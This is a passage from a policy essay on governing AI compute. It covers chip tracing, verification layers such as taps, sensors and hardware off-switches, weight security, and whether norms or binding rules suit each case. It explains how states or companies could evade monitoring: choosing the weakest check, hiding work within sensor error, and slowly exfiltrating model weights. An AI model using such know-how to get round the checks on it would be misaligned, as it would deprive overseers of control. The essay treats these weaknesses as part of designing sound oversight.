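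Sales records narrow the search for secret clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. The largest secret cluster could then have roughly a million chips at most, which is still a very high limit.

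The remote-access rule applies from 758 H100s upward, and a site with that few chips is far too small for satellites to identify. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore has to rely on paperwork, inspections and informants for most sites near the threshold.

### Six layers of verification

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to establish what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out how states could check each other's use of thousands of chips over several months. An inspector would need to establish that the operator did the work it declared, that this work was allowed, that the known data centres ran no other large jobs, and that there were no hidden data centres.

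A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors have a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, a well-informed cheat will use a secret site, and the chance of catching them is about 30%.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence, each of which could in principle cover all four points.

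| Layer | What it observes | What it can prove | Risk to secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Code and data inside the chip | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Low if the features work, high if someone breaks them | Early versions exist, but are probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | That the traffic fits the declared work | High without a secure place to analyse the data | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
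| Physical sensors, with reruns of some work | Power use, heat and similar signals | That declared work accounts for roughly all the computing | Low for the sensors, high for the reruns | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | That a breach happened, but not that none did | Depends on limits to what staff may report | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Answers and contradictions | The same | Depends on the questions | Could start soon |
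| National intelligence | Informants, communications, hacked systems | The same, though other states may not trust it | High, since the target has no say | In use |

Features inside a chip give the most detail, because inspectors don't have to infer from outside what the chip did. They can also protect secrets through a technique called confidential computing, which lets an inspector test a model without seeing its weights and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this with Anthropic. But security features of this type have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. If existing AI chips had faults that nobody could repair, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

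Taps and sensors can be added to existing chips, and both sides can examine the devices first, but their measurements are imprecise. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 5% could hide the work of 5,000 chips, enough for the kind of large project the inspectors are looking for.

One relatively simple way to detect breaches is to monitor traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that an inspector record the time and a digital fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. The operator must later show that its declared work would have produced the same traffic. The inspector doesn't have to trust the chips, but this method can't find undeclared data centres.

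Detection methods that rely on people are the least technical and could start soonest. Large projects involve many people who could report a breach. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a state could use a small, closely watched team instead, and AI that automates engineering will make such teams more capable, so a lack of reports from employees is weak evidence of compliance.

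### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Some researchers want to build verification into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. If someone opens the case, the device erases the secret key it uses to sign its reports.

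In the reporting version, the second processor signs a receipt for each piece of work. The devices add up their receipts and release only a summary, such as a statement that training a model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. An owner who trains a larger model can't produce that statement. Reporting supports a norm because others learn of the breach and decide how to respond.

In the blocking version, the chip enforces a rule directly: it does not run forbidden work, or it stops unless an authority renews its licence. In one scheme, the chip drops to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using caps of this kind to stop any training run above an agreed size. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of separate security circuits across each chip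 to make the block harder to remove.

Petrie and colleagues also describe an option between voluntary norms and enforced rules. An owner voluntarily puts its chips under a rule that it can't remove for a fixed period, and others can check that it has done so. A company that promised to pause could use this to keep itself from breaking the promise if a competitor pulled ahead.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would reveal where chips are but would not switch them off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

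Both versions require trust in the manufacturer. If China received reports from chips designed in the United States, it would have to believe that the designers had not included a way to fake them, and the American owner would have to believe that the reports didn't leak its models. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing the design and letting both sides take apart a random sample of devices.

The blocking version also requires the owner to trust whoever controls the licences. A government that could switch off another country's data centres might do so in an unrelated dispute. Requiring several governments to approve changes to the rules would help, but licences that need regular renewal create a further problem. If every government has to sign each renewal, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing, and if a majority is enough, the minority has to trust the majority. Reporting is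 therefore much easier for rivals to accept, although it leaves them to deal with a breach themselves.

Neither voluntary norms nor enforced rules provide a way to detect what a user intends. A model searching a program for security flaws does much the same calculations whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

### How ready the tools are

Two reviews each rated 20 mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) covered chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covered oversight of models while people use them. The table gives examples from each.

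| Rating | Chips and data centres | Running models |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud usage records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection | Usage metering, customer accounts, output filters, suspension of a model |
| Near term | Location checks, a chip registry | Proof that a model ran in protected hardware |
| Needs research | Counters of operations in the chip, proof of how a model was trained, off-switches | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
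| Speculative | Training runs that need several parties' digital signatures | Energy use per request |

The hardware tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Older chips remain a gap because many lack the firmware for location checks or licences, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

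Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. A company will give up if tampering costs more than obeying. A state has laboratories that can alter a chip's circuits, but altering thousands of chips one by one is impractical. Against a state, the aim is for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. A hidden flaw added in the factory is more dangerous, because it would affect every chip.

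The second review rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as usable now, which means only that at least one major company sells or runs the underlying technology. A provider's usage meter, for example, is reliable for billing but much less reliable as evidence against the provider. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Many of the mechanisms also become ineffective when someone runs a downloaded model.

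### Why running models weakens training rules

Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute to identify which models deserve attention. This worked well when training determined most of what a model could do. Developers can now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's example, an ability might take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that does more computation per answer. The second model's training compute would be a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

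Running a model is also harder to detect from outside than training one. Chips in a training run normally exchange data constantly, which favours a single large site. Copies of a trained model can answer separate requests without communicating with each other, so an operator can spread them over many small sites that satellites would miss.

Training is becoming easier to divide between sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in data centres whose operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Regulators can still use a rule based on training compute to pick out models that need closer examination. To find out how much a model can do in use, they also have to test it with long reasoning and repeated attempts.

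### Weights, and the chance of noticing each breach

Stealing a model's weights may leave only a trace in a network log. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. At a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take about nine days and be much easier to miss among ordinary traffic. If the thief then ran the model privately, the owner might never find out.

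Publication of a model is easy to detect because the publisher wants people to find the file. But others notice only once the file can be downloaded, and an anonymous publisher can remove information about where the model came from.

Nobody has measured the chance of detection for all these breaches, so the estimates below are rough judgements.

| Object | Chance that others notice a breach | Consequence |
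|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Medium for large diversions, low for small ones | Penalties have to be high until most chips report their location |
| Large data centres | High above 10 megawatts if nobody hides them, low for small sites | Rivals could monitor a limit on very large sites, even without a common authority |
| Training runs | High with inspectors inside, low at secret sites | A limit needs access to data centres and a record of where chips are |
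| Rented compute | High with one honest provider, low with front companies or many providers | Providers need a duty to check customers and share warnings |
| Theft of weights | Low | Security matters more than threats of punishment |
| Public release of weights | Almost certain, but too late | Tests and any decision to refuse must come before release |

For model weights, the most useful hardware may be hardware that prevents a breach. Petrie and colleagues suggest encrypting a model so that only approved devices can run it. A thief who copied the file would then also need the key or one of those devices. This could protect a closed model, but it wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone is allowed to download and alter.

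The compute estimates will get worse as better algorithms let smaller sites train equally capable models. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same abilities. They don't expect inspectors to be able to keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely.

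## The arguments for norms, for rules and for combining them

In 2000 the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal described the trade-offs states face when choosing between hard and soft law. Hard law is binding, precise and applied by a third party. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects, so it includes both norms of responsible behaviour and vague treaties. Their reasoning was mainly about states, but much of it also applies to companies.

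### What a binding rule costs

Hard law's main advantage is credibility. A state that breaks a binding commitment harms its reputation more, may face a legal claim, and has often had to pass domestic laws that its own citizens can use against it. Abbott and Snidal expect states to want hard law when cooperation is valuable and cheating would be tempting and harmful.

A limit on training compute needs legal force if a secret breach could win a lasting lead. So does a promise to hold back a dangerous model, since Anthropic kept its pledge to pause only until it stopped expecting rivals to follow. A promise to publish test reports needs legal force less, because anyone can see whether a report exists.

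The first drawback of binding rules is that governments take longer to negotiate them. Governments can at least measure compute in a common unit, but for models they would first have to agree which abilities are too dangerous and how to test for them. The United States avoided such negotiations on chips by writing a rule for everyone who uses its technology, but only a state that controls something others need can do that.

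Hard law also reduces states' sovereignty. A binding limit on compute would need inspectors in data centres that may also serve an army. A binding rule on models might require a government to show outsiders a system it uses to break into foreign networks. The US remote-access rule reduces other countries' sovereignty, because a Malaysian data centre may now need US permission to serve a Chinese customer.

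Finally, uncertainty affects the choice between norms and rules, because states that can't foresee the effects of a commitment prefer one they can revise or leave. The freedom to revise matters more for models than for chips. A count of chips stays accurate for years, although better algorithms change what the chips can do. But a ban on releasing models with a certain ability may become pointless within months if someone publishes an equally capable model. However, the freedom to revise also lets companies weaken their promises, as most of the changes to their safety frameworks did.

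*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) gives another reason to choose soft law. When a breach damages a state's reputation, the victim doesn't receive what the violator lost. If some breaches are likely anyway, both sides may prefer a commitment with a smaller penalty.

Export controls have already moved from hard to soft law once. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's export. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over in 1996 and lets each government decide for itself. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Dominic Ricottone's wiki notes on an article by Abbott and Snidal, describes this as a trade in which the United States accepted a much softer arrangement but got the list of controlled items it wanted and twice as many signatories. The larger membership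 also had a drawback. Wassenaar works by consensus and includes Russia, so it was a poor place to agree on the chip controls of 2022, which the United States adopted alone.

### The case for norms

*Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British research programme K4DD, argues that norms for AI are quick to agree and easy to change, and that they attract more members because they carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance. The recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, applies to all 194 member states. Binding law is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

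The Trump administration prefers norms to rules for companies. At the presentation of the White House accord, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, told senators in April 2026 that broad early regulation of AI is "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*).

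Norms can also apply across countries that share no enforcing authority. No agency can fine both OpenAI and a Chinese developer for the same conduct and expect both to pay. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) therefore proposes "AI safety in parallel". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that, under this approach, neither country should make its own testing or restraint conditional on a concession from the other. The two countries can still compare methods.

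This approach avoids the temptation problem, because each country takes only the precautions it would want whatever its rivals did. For the same reason, it can't bring about a pause that a government would want only if its rival paused too.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* is more hopeful about coordination. It argues that tariffs and export controls failed to discipline American firms in China because their commercial ties were already too deep, whereas the AI frontier still consists of about two dozen labs, most of them tied to a state. The small number helps, but the American labs have looser state ties and investors to satisfy, and two dozen is still a lot of parties when any one of them could undo the promise.

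Some opponents of binding limits are wary of international agreements in general. An article in Lawfare warns that a badly designed agreement limiting American AI could undermine the peace and security it was meant to protect. This risk is a reason to keep early commitments easy to leave, though it applies less to an agreement that only requires countries to share warnings.

### Do pledges delay laws?

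Critics of norms say that weak pledges multiply without changing anything and remove the pressure for law. In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that declarations on AI lose influence over behaviour when governments keep issuing them without building any capacity to enforce them, just as money loses value when a central bank keeps printing it while the economy produces no more goods. Researchers had counted 84 documents of AI ethics principles by 2019, and summits have added many more. Floridi thinks the result can be worse than having no norms, because people believe they are protected and stop demanding regulation.

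Floridi does not reject all soft law. He separates norms that prepare the way for binding law from norms that replace it, and gives four signs of the first kind:

- a review or an expiry date
- a stated timetable for a binding instrument
- specific duties for named actors
- some form of monitoring or reporting

A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law. The White House accord does a little better, because it gives duties to six named companies and provides for audits, though the auditors report to the companies' own boards. It also says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", as quoted in AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, but sets no date for doing so.

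The evidence that pledges crowd out law is weak. Floridi notes that decades of non-binding data protection guidelines shaped Europe's privacy law, and that the AI Act drew on earlier voluntary principles. He thinks AI lacks the conditions that made this possible, such as a dominant regulator and a well-defined subject. But in the United States, California and New York passed laws after companies made voluntary commitments in 2023 and 2024, and those laws require the same kind of safety framework that companies had promised in Seoul. After Trump's voluntary testing order of June 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz said it was now "Congress's turn", according to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*. The space debris guideline also came before the American rule.

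The laws might have come without the pledges, so none of this proves that the pledges helped. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, but the administration opposed one before any company signed the accord. Case studies by the Carnegie Endowment (2000) found that soft law usually supplemented binding law and rarely stood alone.

A pledge can still affect what a later law contains. Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, show that binding and nonbinding instruments can serve as alternatives or complements but often work against each other. AI Central has a similar fear about the accord. The six signatories already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, so a law that copied the accord would cost them little, while smaller competitors would have to build all of this. That is a reasonable worry about a law based on the accord, but lawmakers can address it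 by exempting small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold.

### The case for rules

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it gave one of the best arguments for rules, which is that restraint by one company lets less careful rivals set the pace. A rule puts the same burden on every company. Anthropic has since said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favour of coordinating a slowdown, according to the Center for American Progress.

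Competitors who privately agreed on such limits would risk an antitrust case. Companies have asked for an exemption, but FTC chair Ferguson doubts the sincerity of firms that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits with each other (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than that debate suggests. Sharing test methods is probably much safer legally than agreeing to delay products, so a rule has a greater advantage over a voluntary agreement when the restraint is expensive for companies.

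Rules also bring penalties. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and wants Congress to act, as ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports. By law, agreements between companies and the US committee that reviews foreign investments must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of that committee finds that the accord fails this test and does not change the AI companies' commercial incentives.

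Finally, a company that changes its mind can delete its own promise, but not a legal duty.

The strongest criticism of rules made by one state is that its government can repeal them. In January 2025 Trump told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI models (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). A company that had spent money preparing for the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule gained nothing from doing so, and may be slower to prepare for the next rule.

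Rules made by a single state are also selective. The remote-access rule restricts foreign data centres but not American ones, and the order to withdraw Fable 5 applied to only one company. Such rules may miss the organisations that matter most, and those they cover can complain of unfairness.

The third problem is evasion, and Epoch AI's estimate of the scale of smuggling shows that it is serious. A norm probably wouldn't do better, because smugglers who ignored a rule backed by prison sentences would hardly keep a promise. The better response is to bring more countries under similar rules, which takes negotiation and may have to begin with a norm.

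### Treating a broken promise as deception

A company's voluntary promise can become legally enforceable. Under US consumer law, the FTC can act against a company that tells the public one thing and does another, even if no law required the promise. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) applies this to the eight promises that companies made to the Biden White House, and notes that states have nearly identical powers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC could hold companies to the White House accord in the same way if they publicly pledge to follow it.

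Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) sets out the FTC's three-part test for deception. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, the consumer must be acting reasonably, and the matter must be material, meaning that it affects the consumer's decision. If a company advertises that an independent auditor checks its models but has never hired one, a customer who chose the product because of that claim has a clear complaint.

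The agency has used this power on voluntary schemes before, in numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, which set conditions for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. A first case usually ends in a settlement and an order, and fines generally come only if the company breaks the order. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over a charge that its privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser broke an earlier order.

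This route has several weak points:

- **Wording.** The accord says the signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers of control, and the former investment official points out that nobody can prove such a sentence false. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly. The FTC looks at the overall impression on an ordinary consumer, which helps, but it would have a stronger case over a company's specific claims about its own products.
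- **Materiality.** The FTC once charged Nomi, a firm that tracked shoppers' phones, because it had promised a way to opt out in shops and offered one only online. A dissenting commissioner objected that shoppers would not "have chosen differently" if they had known (ICLE (2017)). An AI company could say the same about model weights. Parents may care whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, but few people choose one by asking who can copy its weights.
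- **Incentives.** If a precise promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will prefer a vague promise or none.
- **The enforcer.** In April 2026 the FTC had only two of its five commissioners, and Ferguson said it must not become a general AI regulator. In December 2025 it had set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing company, without a request from the company (Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*). It does still pursue false claims about what AI products can do, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*.

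So far the route has produced investigations. The day after the accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry had been under way for months, so the accord can't have prompted it, and the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks later. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it wanted marketing materials and documents on security incidents, which suggests that it is comparing what the companies said with what they did. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws the day before the subpoenas.

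Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the administration's wider approach as rejecting sweeping new legislation, relying on self-policing, and promising to enforce existing laws strictly. That approach can punish a company for making a false statement, but it can do much less about one that takes the risk and says nothing.

### A code that shows compliance with a law

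The European Union supplements a law with a voluntary code. The AI Act sets safety and security duties for developers but gives little detail on how to carry them out. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted with contributions from developers, researchers and campaign groups. Developers that sign the code can show that they meet their legal duties by following it, while those that don't sign have the same duties and must persuade the Commission in some other way.

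In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the Act provides the obligation and an authority to apply it, and the code adds precision. For instance, the Act imposes a general duty to report serious incidents, and the code sets deadlines for doing so, including five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights. Experts can also revise a code faster than legislators can amend the Act, which partly addresses the concern about uncertainty.

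OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. These refusals are weak evidence that the code places real demands on companies, since a company that expected no burden would have had little reason to refuse. Meta must still comply with the Act, whereas a company that stays out of the White House accord has no obligations under it.

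The arrangement can fail in two ways. The code lets developers define how much risk is acceptable, so a signatory can write a loose framework and follow it faithfully. The Commission may also lack enough skilled staff to tell a good safety assessment from one that is merely long. It has announced no fines under these rules so far, and it is too early to say whether the code has changed how companies build or release models. Several signatories had safety frameworks before the code existed.

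### Access in return for compliance

A government or company that controls chips or models can set conditions for access to them. The recipient might agree to check its customers, report where its chips are or deny access to certain firms. The supplier needs no legal authority over the recipient, because it can easily refuse the next delivery. This is a repeated game, and it works for as long as the recipient wants the next generation of chips.

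The Emirati AI company G42 shows what such an offer can achieve. In late 2023 G42, which had close ties to Chinese suppliers, said it would phase out their hardware to keep its access to American technology. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. More recently, chip suppliers have used a similar threat of lost access to make cloud companies drop Chinese customers. American export controls backed the offer in both cases, so neither case shows that a supplier would set such conditions without them.

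Conditions on access compete with the supplier's other aims. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) identifies three purposes in that rule: control over the technology, promotion of American products, and leverage in deals with other countries. Strict conditions help control the technology but may send buyers elsewhere. A government that uses chips as leverage in a broader negotiation may give up the safety conditions in exchange for something else. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025 to spread American AI technology abroad (Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, 2025), could serve any of the three purposes.

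The supplier also has to know whether the recipient is complying. *Verifying The Stack* (2026), a proposal by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, argues that coalitions such as Pax Silica will increasingly depend on technical proof that partners can be trusted. Without such proof, a buyer can accept the conditions and then break them, as prosecutors say the defendants in the Supermicro case did, using dummy servers. Conditions also have no force over a buyer who doesn't want the product, as the few sales under the H200 licences for China suggest.

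Conditional access to a model works only while the developer keeps the weights private. A developer that publishes them can attach a licence, but must then find violators and sue them to enforce it.

### Which instrument fits which object

The table matches each object to the instrument that seems to fit it best. The entries are judgements based on who controls the object, how visible a breach would be and whether anyone can undo the damage.

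| Object | Best-fitting instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | Enforced rule, with easier terms for buyers who accept location checks | Few firms make the chips and inspectors can count them, but smuggling pays too well for a promise to stop it |
| Rented compute | Enforced duty on providers to check customers, backed by the threat of losing chip supplies | Providers served Chinese developers while they thought it legal, and they need the next delivery |
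| Very large training runs in rival states | Parallel national rules first, then a binding limit once inspectors have access | No authority covers both sides, and a secret breach could win a lasting lead |
| Testing and reporting by developers | Voluntary code tied to a law | Test methods change quickly, and the law still binds companies that refuse the code |
| Release of a powerful closed model | Enforced rule with published criteria and a right of appeal | Competition weakens promises to wait, and secret criteria invite favouritism |
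| Publication of model weights | Compulsory testing before release, plus a norm among countries whose developers publish weights | Nobody can recall the file, and one country's rule does not bind developers elsewhere |
| Security of unreleased weights | Enforced standard with confidential audits | Thefts are hard to notice, and full disclosure would help thieves |
| Public claims about safety | Consumer law | The power already exists, but it needs a clear statement that is false and matters to customers |
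| Warnings about AI incidents between governments | Norm | No court could compel a warning, and both sides gain from receiving them |
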